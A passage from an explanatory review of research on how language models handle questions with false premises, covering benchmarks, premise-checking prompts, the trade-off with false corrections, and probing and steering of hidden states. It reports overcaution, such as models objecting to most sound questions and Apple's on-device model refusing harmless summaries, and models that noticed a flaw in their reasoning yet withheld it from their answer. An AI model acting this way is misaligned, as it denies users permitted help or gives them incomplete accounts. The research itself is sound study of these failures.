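Ashita Orbis also suspected that models trained on Claude's output would be better at objecting to nonsense. Anthropic has said that the makers of Kimi, MiniMax and DeepSeek models collected large numbers of exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million in MiniMax's case. These companies' models showed no such advantage, averaging 0.646 against 0.656 for models with no known link to Claude.

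The reason Claude models object so much more often is still unclear. Arena suspects specific training choices, and Ashita Orbis points to Anthropic's published guidance that Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". That is plausible, but testing it would require two versions of a model that differ only in this training.

### Reasoning mode and long replies

Reasoning mode doesn't reliably help on BullshitBench. Ashita Orbis compared 25 models at different reasoning levels and found that more reasoning helped eight, hurt eleven and made no clear difference to six. Claude models gained 0.043 points on average and the others lost 0.037, both small changes on a scale from 0 to 2. Moonshot's Kimi models lost much more, 0.273 points.

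Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they are given, much as AbstentionBench argues about missing information. Gostev offers the same explanation after reading GPT-5.4's written reasoning. He often found one line questioning the premise, followed by 20 paragraphs trying to solve the problem. His impression fits the explanation, but he gives no count.

Ashita Orbis proposes reply length as another cause. With more reasoning, Claude's replies became 47 characters shorter on average, while other models' replies became 155 characters longer. The judges have to decide whether the answer outweighs the objection, so a longer answer might outweigh an objection that the model still makes.

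The evidence for this is weak. The replies average around 4,000 characters, and an extra 155 is about two lines of text. Across the 25 models, the correlation between the change in length and the change in score is −0.379. Even if the correlation is real, it accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the score changes, and with so few models it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

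Length may also be a result of failure rather than its cause. A model can reject a meaningless metric in a paragraph but needs a page to invent a procedure for measuring it. Among models with no known link to Claude, green replies are on average about half as long as red ones, as one would expect if the judges were grading correctly. Claude's green and red replies are equally long, so the judges must have told them apart by something other than length.

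One example in the critique is Gemini 3 Pro's other attempt at the legal question mentioned above. With reasoning enabled, the model called it "a magnificent question" and built an answer from theories of psychology and persuasion. All three judges scored the answer 0. Ashita Orbis sees deeper understanding in this reply, but the quoted passage contains no objection to the question and would leave a user more convinced that it made sense.

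The critique recommends adjusting scores for length, which would probably make them less accurate. If models write more because they have accepted the nonsense, the adjustment would restore some of the points they deserved to lose. Researchers could learn more by taking replies with a clear objection and adding useful advice of different lengths. If the grades fell as a result, the judges would be penalising length itself.

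### Separate grades for noticing and telling

Ashita Orbis also proposes grading each reply twice. One grade, from 0 to 2, would record whether the reply shows no sign, an implicit sign or an explicit sign that the model noticed the flaw. The other would record whether the objection is absent or buried, present but secondary, or the main message. Three replies already described might receive these grades:

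| Reply | Noticing | Telling | Actual grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning: "There is zero attributable elasticity" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: "Fiduciary Intensity" isn't a standard legal term, followed by a way to score it | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning: "a magnificent question", followed by an answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second reply gets only 1 for noticing because it just calls the term non-standard. Many real ideas have no standard name, so this doesn't amount to recognising that the term refers to nothing.

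These grades would settle the factual part of the dispute. If low-scoring models usually noticed the flaws but rarely told the user, Ashita Orbis would be right that the leaderboard mostly ranks ways of replying. If they rarely did either, "detection rate" would be a fair name for the score. Developers would also know what to work on, since a model that notices flaws but doesn't mention them needs different training from one that misses them.

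Which grade should decide the ranking depends on what one values. For someone about to act on the reply, being told that the question makes no sense matters more. A third grade for useful help would address the complaint that the benchmark penalises helpfulness, provided it counted help with the user's real goal and not with the invented concept. Kimi's suggestion about the health code would score well on this grade, but a formula for fiduciary intensity would not.

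Even then, graders who see only the final reply can't tell whether the model detected a flaw that it didn't mention. In the GPT-5.4 cases that Gostev describes, the doubt sometimes appeared in a single line of the written reasoning. To find such cases, testers would have to read that reasoning or ask the model separately whether the concept exists, as Hu and colleagues did with the tigers' eggs.

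## What checking premises costs on ordinary questions

Asking a model separately whether a premise is true can be used to improve its answers as well as to test it. A program can have the model list a question's premises, check each one and answer accordingly. Wang and colleagues compared such methods with answering directly, on both false-premise questions and ordinary ones. The methods that caught more false premises generally also made more false corrections. Because most real questions have no false premise, the false corrections usually outweighed the benefit.

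### Four sets of questions

The comparison uses four datasets, each with both kinds of question.

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Source of the false premises | Share with a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (QA)² | Search-engine queries | Searchers' own mistakes | 50% |
| CREPE | Reddit posts | Posters' own mistakes | 26% |
| Syn-QA² | Facts in Wikidata, a public database | A program that swaps one name | 50% |
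| Cancer-Myth | Language models | Common myths about cancer | 80% |

One query in the (QA)² dataset reads "Where was the Titanic built Southampton". The searcher seems to think the ship was built in Southampton, but it was built in Belfast. Each entry links to a web page with relevant evidence. The dataset has equal numbers of flawed and sound queries, so it can't be used to estimate how often searchers make mistakes.

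*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) took 8,466 questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Hu and colleagues found this collection too dependent on expert knowledge for their purposes. One poster asked how power plants store current, wrongly assuming that they do. Two annotators read each question with its most upvoted comment and judged whether the comment identified a false premise. A third settled disagreements.

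These labels depend heavily on the comment. People who had it scored 85.1 out of 100 on a measure that gives both labels equal weight, while people who searched the web scored 70.9. Yu and colleagues examined 44 of the searchers' errors and found that five came from wrong labels in CREPE and 19 from real disagreement about what a question meant or whether its premise was worth correcting. For example, CREPE marks a question about how insects survive winter "when they have such a short lifespan" as flawed, because some insects live longer.

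Syn-QA²'s questions resemble those that KG-FPQ's program generates. Syn-QA² takes a true fact, replaces one name with that of a similar person or thing, and builds a question from each version. One false-premise question is "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" A manual check of the 1,953 pairs kept 1,165 and removed the other 40%, in which the swap hadn't made the premise false.

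The fourth dataset comes from *Cancer-Myth*, by Zhu, Chen and colleagues. Three cancer physicians first assessed models' answers to real patients' questions. The answers were generally accurate but often left false premises uncorrected. The researchers then had language models write questions based on 994 myths, and physicians verified the 585 in the final set. One asks about guide-dog breeders for a nephew with retinoblastoma, an eye cancer, and apparently assumes that he will go blind. None of the leading models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected more than 43% of the false premises. The questions are adversarial, so the low scores are partly by design. Physicians confirmed that another 150 questions have no false premise.

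### From plain answering to checking each premise

In direct answering, the simplest method, the prompt doesn't mention false premises. In a second method, Self-Dual-Critique, the prompt instructs the model to look for errors before it answers. In a third, FP Identification, the model first checks whether the question contains a false assumption. If it finds one, it must explain it. Otherwise, it answers normally.

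The most elaborate methods work premise by premise. For the question about Goethe, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model lists the premises, such as "Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe".
2. The same model or a separate fact-checking model labels each one true or false.
3. The model receives the verdicts. It corrects any premise labelled false, or answers directly if there are none.

PreWoMe is a variant in which the model writes feedback on the question and a guideline for answering it, instead of one-word verdicts.

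Wang and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, in which a program called GEPA repeatedly rewrites the instructions and keeps the versions that score best. They tuned one prompt on false-premise questions only and another on both false-premise and ordinary questions. Other methods changed the model itself, either by training it further or by switching off parts of the network that earlier research had linked to accepting false premises.

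The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash and four open models with about 8 billion parameters each. The models worked with no sources, with four retrieved passages, or with all the available passages. In one setting, Gemini could also search the web.

Grades run from 1 to 5, whether the question's premise is true or false. A reply gets a 1 if it accepts or ignores a false premise or objects to a true one, and a 3 if it expresses doubt without deciding whether the premise is true.

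Gemini 3 Flash also graded the replies. Its grades agreed well with those of three graduate students on samples from three of the four datasets. The students didn't grade the fourth, Cancer-Myth, which requires medical knowledge.

### More caught, more wrongly rejected

The table gives Gemini 3 Flash's average scores on Cancer-Myth without sources, calculated from the published distribution of grades.

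| Method | False-premise questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 2.19 | 5.00 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 3.01 | 4.89 |
| Self-Dual-Critique | 3.16 | 3.90 |
| Extracting and checking each premise | 3.30 | 3.87 |
| PreWoMe | 4.52 | 3.64 |
| FP Identification | 4.70 | 1.21 |
| Prompt tuned on false premises only | 4.90 | 2.56 |

When Gemini answered directly, it accepted or ignored the false premise in 69% of the flawed questions, but it never objected to a sound question. FP Identification raised the share of flawed questions on which Gemini earned full marks from 29% to 92%, but it also made Gemini object outright to 94% of the sound questions.

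The performance of the two tuned prompts depended heavily on the examples used to tune them. The one tuned only on false premises earned full marks on 97% of the flawed questions but 21% of the sound ones. The one tuned on both kinds earned full marks on 50% of the flawed questions and 96% of the sound ones. Zhu, Chen and colleagues had found a similar trade-off. Their tuned prompts raised accuracy on false premises to as much as 80%, but models then reported false premises in 41% of the sound questions, and scores on other medical tests fell by a tenth.

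After further training on Cancer-Myth, Qwen2.5-7B got the lowest score on every sound cancer question. Wang and colleagues had mixed false-premise questions with ordinary school science questions, as Hu and colleagues had done to stop MACAW objecting to everything. But Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its sound questions, so every cancer question in the training mixture had a false premise. The model had apparently learned to object to questions about cancer. FalseQA guards against this kind of shortcut by pairing its false-premise questions with similar sound ones.

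The pattern also holds outside medicine. Across the four datasets and five models, better results on false premises nearly always came with worse results on ordinary questions.

### Why true premises fail the check

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues skipped the extraction step and gave the checkers premises that people had written out. The table shows how often Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning mode gave the right verdict.

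| Dataset and sources | False premises | True premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth, no sources | 93.0% | 32.8% |
| Cancer-Myth, web search | 96.0% | 31.0% |
| Syn-QA², no sources | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| Syn-QA², web search | 93.7% | 76.3% |

A checker that labelled everything false would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Gemini's scores on Cancer-Myth were fairly close to that, as were the small open models' scores on Syn-QA² unless they were given a few relevant passages.

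Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject whatever they can't prove. The prompt probably contributes, because it allows only the words "true" and "false". With no option for "unknown", a cautious model that has no evidence either way may choose "false".

The Cancer-Myth figure may also be too low because of how the true premises were written. One of the researchers extracted 116 true premises from the 100 sound test questions, a task that required no medical training. In one question, a pregnant woman's oncologist has strongly recommended ending the pregnancy, and her husband asks about surrogacy agencies. The extracted premise is that ending the pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment. That is doubtful as a general statement, since many women can have treatment while pregnant. There is some reason for a checker to reject this sentence when it is given without the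 oncologist's advice. Syn-QA² avoids this problem because its facts are simple, but Gemini still rejected about a quarter of the true premises there.

Web search barely changed how many true premises the checker accepted. The number rose from 222 to 229 out of 300 on Syn-QA² and fell from 38 to 36 on Cancer-Myth. Without sources, reasoning mode lowered the share of true cancer premises that Gemini accepted from 32.8% to 21.6%, possibly because a model that thinks longer about an isolated claim finds more reasons to doubt it.

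### How common are false premises?

Whether checking premises is worthwhile depends on how many real questions are flawed. Wang and colleagues estimated that share at 13% using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They drew 500 messages that ended with a question mark, and one researcher labelled them until 100 had a clear label. Two others each relabelled half.

The second labels matched the first 85% of the time. That sounds high, but it means disagreement about 15 questions, more than the 13 counted as flawed. If both rounds flagged 13% of the questions at random, they would agree on

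0.13² + 0.87² ≈ 77%

of them by chance. Kappa would then be about (0.85 − 0.77) ÷ (1 − 0.77), or roughly 0.34, far below the 0.767 for FLUB's joke types. The researcher also discarded questions that needed expert knowledge to judge, and false premises may be more common among those.

Other estimates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

| Questions | Share with a false premise | What the figure covers |
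|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 13% | 100 questions with a clear label |
| Explain Like I'm Five, CREPE | 26% | Includes premises that the comment only partly rejects |
| Explain Like I'm Five, stricter count | 10% | Leaves out partly rejected premises |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | Under 5% | A heavily filtered set |
| AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit | 3.3% | Only questions that a doctor redirected |

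The second to fourth figures come from Yu and colleagues, who took the stricter count from another team's work. The last comes from *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5 to compare patients' questions with doctors' answers and kept 1,103 of 33,090 exchanges. A physician who checked 60 exchanges GPT-5 had not flagged found one missed case, which would raise the share to about 5%.

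The AskDocs figure doesn't support Wang and colleagues' expectation that false premises are more common in lay people's medical questions. It doesn't refute that expectation either, because an exchange doesn't count as redirected if the doctor corrects a small mistake and still answers the original question.

### When does checking pay?

With the 13% estimate, Wang and colleagues combine the two scores:

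weighted score = 0.13 × (score on false-premise questions) + 0.87 × (score on ordinary questions).

If 13% of questions have false premises and 87% are ordinary, Gemini's direct answers on Cancer-Myth average 0.13 × 2.19 + 0.87 × 5.00 = 4.63. PreWoMe averages 0.13 × 4.52 + 0.87 × 3.64 = 3.75, so it scores lower overall even though it scores more than twice as high on false-premise questions.

The same formula gives a break-even condition. Suppose a method gains *G* points on false-premise questions and loses *L* points on ordinary ones, and a share *p* of all questions have a false premise. The weighted score rises only if

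*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *G* ÷ *L* > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

With *p* = 0.13, the right-hand side is 0.87 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 6.7. A method therefore has to gain at least 6.7 points on false premises for every point it loses on ordinary questions.

| Method (Gemini 3 Flash, Cancer-Myth, no sources) | Gain | Loss | Gain ÷ loss | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | – | – | – | 4.63 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 0.82 | 0.11 | 7.5 | 4.65 |
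| Self-Dual-Critique | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.9 | 3.80 |
| Extracting and checking each premise | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.0 | 3.80 |
| PreWoMe | 2.33 | 1.36 | 1.7 | 3.75 |
| Prompt tuned on false premises only | 2.71 | 2.44 | 1.1 | 2.86 |
| FP Identification | 2.51 | 3.79 | 0.7 | 1.66 |

Only the prompt tuned on both kinds passes, and it barely does. Its ratio averages almost exactly 6.7 across all four source settings, so it ties with direct answering. The comparison may favour it slightly, because Gemini graded the replies both in tuning and in the final test.

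The 95% confidence interval for the 13% runs from roughly 8% to 21%, which accounts for sampling error but not disagreement about the labels. At 8%, the required ratio is 0.92 ÷ 0.08 = 11.5, and none of these methods reaches it. At 21%, the required ratio is 0.79 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 3.8. The prompt tuned on both kinds easily exceeds that, but the others still fall short. PreWoMe would give a net benefit only if about 37% of questions had a false premise, well above even CREPE's share.

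The result is therefore robust to the estimate, but it depends on what the scales measure. A model that never objected to anything would score 1 on every false-premise question and 5 on every ordinary one, which gives

0.13 × 1 + 0.87 × 5 = 4.48.

That beats every method in the table except direct answering and the prompt tuned on both kinds. The grades for ordinary questions don't depend on whether the answer is right, so the weighted score measures only how well a model decides when to object. Wang and colleagues call it expected question-answering performance, but that name is too broad, because making ordinary answers more accurate would not raise the score.

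### Where a missed premise does more harm

The weighted score also counts a point lost on either scale as equally bad. If missing a false premise does *c* times as much harm as a false correction, the required ratio falls to 6.7 ÷ *c*. PreWoMe, at 1.7, would be worthwhile if missing a false premise were about four times as harmful as a false correction. Extracting and checking each premise would be worthwhile at about seven times, and FP Identification at about ten.

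Such factors are plausible for some medical questions. In an example from Sambara and colleagues, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe, which is now red, and asks how best to remove a splinter. Her question assumes that she can treat the toe at home. Physicians judged that she should go straight to an emergency department, because foot infections can be dangerous for people with diabetes. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter if the toe was red, then explained how to approach it safely. Google's MedGemma gave step-by-step instructions.

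A doctor in the same position would redirect her. The physicians on the team say doctors do this when acting on the original assumption would be harmful or impossible. A needless warning might waste this patient's afternoon, while missing the problem could do her much more harm.

False corrections can do harm in medicine too. If a model wrongly told the couple in the surrogacy question that their oncologist's advice rested on a myth, they might delay treatment. A needless correction of a sound question about drug doses could be just as serious. The factor *c* therefore varies by question, and a single value for all of medicine would be hard to justify. A model could reasonably object more readily when a patient proposes something dangerous and less readily when a doctor has already examined the patient.

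### Can models improve on both kinds of question?

Some results show gains on false premises without a matching loss on ordinary questions. When Gemini 3 Flash answered Syn-QA² questions directly, web search raised the share of false-premise questions on which it earned full marks from 76% to 89%. The rate at which it outright "corrected" true premises stayed at 8%. Search let Gemini look up obscure facts, and the prompt didn't tell it to be any more suspicious than before. On Cancer-Myth, the share with full marks was 29% with or without search.

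PreWoMe raised a small Gemma model's scores on both halves of Syn-QA², from about 3.1 to 3.5 on false-premise questions and from 3.1 to 3.7 on ordinary ones. The score on ordinary questions rose because the model gave fewer hesitant replies, even though it made false corrections on slightly more of these questions (24%, up from 21%). The scale doesn't measure whether the more definite replies were right.

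Reasoning mode can help when a model writes a full reply. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, using about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They worded each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports it. A reply counted as correct if it agreed with a true claim or disagreed with a false one. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the result with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

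| Model | Correct on false claims | Correct on true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% → 73.2% | 70.4% → 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% → 58.1% | 64.2% → 75.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% → 68.3% | 74.3% → 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% → 73.7% | 87.2% → 86.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% → 66.3% | 80.0% → 77.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% → 67.2% | 76.8% → 69.8% |

The first two models improved on both kinds of claim, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. GPT-5 Mini gained 5.0 points and lost 0.2, which easily passes the break-even test. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about five points for each point lost, which narrowly fails it. The Qwen models gained only about two points for each point lost.

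These percentages don't measure false corrections exactly, because a neutral reply to a true claim also counts as wrong. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that models with reasoning gave fewer neutral replies, which may explain part of the improvement on true claims. They also warn that these models' wrong answers became more decisive. When users demanded an article, models with reasoning still failed to challenge 37% to 70% of the false claims.

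*FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, found that models wrongly corrected only about 1% of sound questions, although some corrected false premises far more often than others. But the sound questions came at the start of each conversation, before any false ones, so the test wouldn't detect a model that became suspicious after several of the user's mistakes and objected to a later sound question. The 1% is also an average over all models, including those that seldom correct anything.

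Most of the evidence for the trade-off comes from small models. Gemini 3 Flash, the only large commercial model in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, was far better than the small ones at recognising true premises on Syn-QA². The trade-off may be smaller for the strongest models of late 2026, especially on facts they can look up, but those results don't show how much smaller.

A model can also err by declining too few questions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* audited Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is available to app developers. The model invented answers to 69.1% of the false-premise questions (95% interval 60% to 77%) but wrongly declined only one of the 150 ordinary questions (0.7%).

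The break-even rule implies that a model that accepts false premises this often would benefit a lot from objecting more. Mistral's Ministral 3B, which the audit also tested, invented answers to only 7.3% of the false-premise questions, 62 percentage points fewer. At a ratio of 6.7, that difference would offset about nine extra points of wrongly declined ordinary questions, so Ministral would make fewer errors overall unless it declined about one in ten of them.

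These rates may be slightly inaccurate because a program graded the answers by looking for set phrases used to decline a question or challenge its premise. It could count an objection in unusual words as an invented answer.

The 0.7% figure also doesn't carry over to other tasks. The same Apple model refused to summarise 57 of 310 harmless texts (18.4%), while the three comparison models refused none. Apple's more permissive setting made practically no difference. A set of short factual questions would have missed this problem, so testers need ordinary requests of the kinds users make.

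The audit also tested a remedy that needs no fact-checker, in which an app asks the model the same question several times and declines to answer if the replies disagree. In the audit's test, this cut confidently invented answers from 75% to 3% and raised accuracy on the questions still answered from 43% to 83%. The method takes several runs per question and leaves more questions unanswered, but developers can adjust both.

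## Do models recognise a flaw they do not mention?

A model that gives a number for cot(−540°) may have missed that the expression is undefined, or it may have recognised the problem and answered anyway. The reply and its score are the same in both cases. Asking separately about the flaw, as in the tigers'-eggs pilot, shows only that a model can recognise the flaw once someone points it out. Du and Hu therefore examined the internal states of models just before the models began to answer.

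### Matched prompts in mathematics and code

Models sometimes answer 0 when asked for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined because the cotangent is the cosine divided by the sine, and the sine of −540° is 0. They also sometimes answer "True" to the Python expression (1).startswith("1"), which causes an error because numbers have no "startswith" function.

Du and Hu had a language model write 800 pairs each of mathematics and Python prompts. Both prompts in a pair use the same kind of operation, but only one has an answer. The impossible prompts break formal rules, so a program can check most of the labels. The researchers gave the prompts to 11 open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

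### Finding a direction

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. One can picture the list as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Du and Hu looked for a direction in that space that separates impossible prompts from answerable ones:

1. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything.
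2. They found the 100 directions along which the answerable prompts varied most, which mainly reflect topic and wording, and removed them from every hidden state.
3. Using half of the prompts, they averaged what was left for each kind and subtracted one average from the other:

   *d* = (average for impossible prompts − average for answerable prompts), scaled to length 1.

4. They scored each remaining prompt by how closely its hidden state pointed along *d*.

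The mean AUC was 0.939 over the 22 combinations of model and subject. In a random pair of one impossible and one answerable prompt, the impossible one gets the higher score about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure is not the share of impossible prompts that models recognise.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of impossibility. The table gives results from an earlier round with eight models.

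| Kind of impossible prompt | Example | AUC, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor with an irrational number | gcd(6, π) | 1.00 in all eight |
| Square root of a negative number | √−9 in the real numbers | 1.00 in all eight |
| Division by zero in Python | 1 / 0 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Undefined trigonometric value | tan(π/2) | 0.67–0.87 |
| Item missing from a Python list | [1,2,3][10] | 0.58–0.98 |
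| Inverse of a matrix that has none | rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) | 0.55–0.96 |

The signal is nearly perfect when a single symbol reveals the flaw and weaker when the model has to calculate or count to find it. The cotangent example belongs to one of the weaker groups, so a model that answers 0 may well have missed the flaw.

Du and Hu rule out five other explanations, including prompt length and difficulty, but not vocabulary. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, shows how much vocabulary can matter. On SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, a classifier using five models' hidden states reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, while one using only the words of the question reached 0.87.

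### Recognition and refusal

Earlier research had found a direction that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. Du and Hu reconstructed it from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts and compared it with the impossibility direction. The two were nearly at right angles, with a mean cosine of 0.087, or about 85 degrees. The angle was similar in models before instruction training, which also had the impossibility signal. Du and Hu conclude that models represent the impossibility but that their trained refusal mechanism doesn't use it.

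They also looked for strict refusals, such as "I cannot answer", in eight combinations of model and subject, and found none in the 50 impossible prompts given to each. But a correct reply need not be a refusal. For cot(−540°), for example, it is "undefined". By the paper's labels, 184 of 386 replies in those combinations (48%) acknowledged that there was no valid answer. Since models can evidently do this without refusing, there is little reason to expect the mechanism for refusing harmful requests to be involved.

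A more informative comparison uses only impossible prompts. Du and Hu computed the direction from the prompts the model answered anyway to those where it acknowledged the problem. The cosine similarity between this direction and the impossibility direction averaged 0.40 across the six combinations with the better-checked labels. It was positive in all eight combinations, though the margin of error included zero in three.

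A positive cosine here means that the prompts a model answered anyway had, on average, a weaker impossibility signal than those it challenged, so some of the failures may be partly failures to recognise the flaw. The AUC of 0.939 can't show whether this is so, because it covers both the prompts that models handled well and those they got wrong.

### Strengthening and weakening the signal

A signal that can be read from a model's hidden state may have no effect on what the model writes. Du and Hu tested whether this one does by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden state, or subtracting it, while the model writes. They added it on answerable prompts to see whether the model would start calling them invalid, and subtracted it on impossible prompts to see whether the model would stop objecting. As a control, they did the same with a random direction of equal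 size.

There were 24 tests, one for each combination of four models, three sets of prompts and two directions of change. In the third set, each pair of questions was about a passage that answers only one of them. In ten tests, all in mathematics or code, steering at the best of four strengths changed 33 to 52 percentage points more of the replies than the random direction did. Another ten tests showed smaller positive effects, and the other four had too few usable replies to measure. In one of the clearest cases, Mistral-7B on code, the effect rose from 2 to 35 percentage points as the steering got stronger.

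The random control makes it unlikely that just any disturbance would have the same effect. But at the highest steering strength, 92% of Mistral-7B's replies to answerable mathematics prompts were garbled or repetitive. The labels are another weakness, because language models helped to assign them and the first author reviewed only the uncertain cases. A second pass overturned 10 of 37 apparent changes in one set, although the best result there stayed the same.

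These tests show that the signal can affect behaviour, but they made the models worse by causing them to object to sound prompts or accept impossible ones. A fix would have to strengthen the signal on impossible prompts that a model would otherwise answer. A rougher test, which used text patterns to grade replies, did this on 16 models. It reduced invented answers by 13 percentage points in mathematics, 9 in code and less than 1 on the passage questions.

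Steering can also change how often a model declines without making it better at choosing which questions to decline. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, steered two models on questions about passages. At full steering strength, the models declined 97% of the unanswerable questions, but also 95% of the answerable ones.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, suggest why a signal might not be enough. Just before a model writes its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention:

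margin = (score of the likeliest answering word) − (score of the likeliest abstaining word).

The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. Across ten models, the margin favoured an answer on 27% of unanswerable questions. Parts of the network that promote answering acted in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result.

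This measure works better for questions with missing information than for questions with false premises, because it counts "No" and "In fact" as the start of an answer, and a correction could easily begin with either.

### Does the result extend to false premises?

Du and Hu applied the direction they had found in mathematics to 687 pairs from FalseQA. How well the signal carried over varied by model, with AUCs from 0.59 to 0.90 across eight models. They didn't try steering on these questions, and they limit their main claims to formal impossibility.

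Real users' mistakes are harder to detect. Wagner tested five models on 1,000 questions from CREPE, the Reddit collection, half of them with false premises. The best internal direction reached an AUC of 0.74 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 for the words alone. The models answered flawed questions about as confidently as sound ones, so their confidence was almost useless for telling the two apart (0.49 to 0.58). Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave at most 0.67. The internal signal therefore contained information missing from the models' own answers about the premise, but it was far weaker than in mathematics, perhaps partly because many CREPE questions require expert knowledge.

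A model's written reasoning sometimes shows directly that it recognised a flaw. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes a knitting problem with contradictory facts, in which Maria used both a quarter of a skein and 182 yards. The paper reports that a model dealt with the contradiction in its reasoning but didn't mention it in its answer. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini did the same on other problems. Fan and colleagues checked each step of models' reasoning about problems with a missing fact. Most reasoning models noted early on that the problem might be unsolvable, but few kept to that view. Such doubts are good evidence of recognition only if models express them less often about sound problems.

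### The conversational account

Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) offer a different explanation, that models go along with a user's assumptions as cooperative speakers do. If a colleague says "I have to pick up my sister", a listener who didn't know about the sister normally accepts that she exists without interrupting. Sieker and colleagues point out that taking things for granted makes conversation efficient but is risky when the assumption is false. Even asking for the value of cot(−540°) presupposes that it has one.

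On this account, a model should do better when the doubtful claim is the subject of the question. KG-FPQ reports that one model rejected about twice as many falsehoods in yes/no questions as in questions that assumed them. But a direct question may also help a model retrieve a fact it would otherwise overlook, so the result fits both explanations. Cooperation doesn't fully explain how people respond to false premises either, since politeness doesn't explain the Moses illusion.

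*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compares how well models reject false premises with how well they judge replies to them. The judging model saw a German political question, a statement of its false premise and a reply, and had to decide whether the reply accepted the premise, rejected it or was unclear. The table gives the percentage correct on two datasets.

| Model | Scenarios: own replies | Scenarios: judging | Claims: own replies | Claims: judging |
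|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 33 | 10 | 38 |
| Llama 8B | 16 | 44 | 21 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 78 | 38 | 63 |

The models mostly did better as judges, but random guessing among three labels would be right about a third of the time, so Mistral's 33% is no evidence of understanding. GPT-4o's gain on the second dataset is more convincing, but the judge was told which premise is false. The comparison shows that a model can recognise a correction it failed to make, but not that it had noticed the flaw when it replied.

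*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) suggests that a model may instead be answering a slightly different question from the one the user asked. Du and Hu's examples fit this well. Zero is the correct value of tan(−540°), and "True" would be correct if the Python expression had contained the text "1" instead of the number. A model that misread the question this way would have no flaw to report.

### What each account predicts about fixes

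If models go along with assumptions out of cooperativeness, inviting them to object should help. If they recognise flaws but don't act on them, connecting the internal signal to the reply should help. Neither approach would be enough for flaws that a model doesn't recognise.

Wagner tried both approaches on 120 flawed and 120 sound CREPE questions. One prompt asked for an answer, and the other told the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering. In a third set-up, a program read the internal signal and used the second prompt only for the roughly 35% of questions that looked most suspicious. A control used the second prompt for about as many questions, chosen at random.

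| Set-up | Llama 3.1 8B: flawed questions challenged | Llama 3.1 8B: sound questions challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: flawed | Qwen2.5-7B: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always invited to object | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Invited at random | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Invited when the signal was high | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The invitation had a large effect, as the conversational account predicts. But Qwen challenged sound questions as often as flawed ones, so reluctance to object can't have been its only problem. The internal signal made the objections more selective. Wagner says it roughly tripled their precision, which overstates the gain. For Llama, the share of justified objections rose from 56% to 75% on a set with equal numbers of flawed and sound questions.

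This still isn't good enough for ordinary use, where far fewer questions are flawed. With the signal, Llama's rate of justified objections rose by three percentage points for each point added to its rate of false ones, but the break-even rule requires 6.7 points if 13% of questions have false premises. Llama can also misidentify the flaw. When it was always invited to object, only 53% of its explicit objections to flawed questions were supported by the reference corrections, according to an automatic check.

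The signal is more useful when information is missing. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the parts of the network they had identified and used it to decide when to abstain. Its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own and produced less than half as many needless abstentions.

Steering is less effective against confident mistakes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) steered three models towards "unknown" on questions about obscure facts. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions the models had got wrong with low confidence, but by only 2 to 5 points on those they had got wrong with high confidence. Models are about as confident when they answer CREPE's flawed questions as when they answer its sound ones, so steering may do little to help with many false-premise questions.

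## Can the scores be trusted over time?

A model may also correct a flawed question because it has seen the question and the right answer before. People enjoy sharing trick questions, so the questions spread quickly online, and developers collect them to train models.

### The forum as training data

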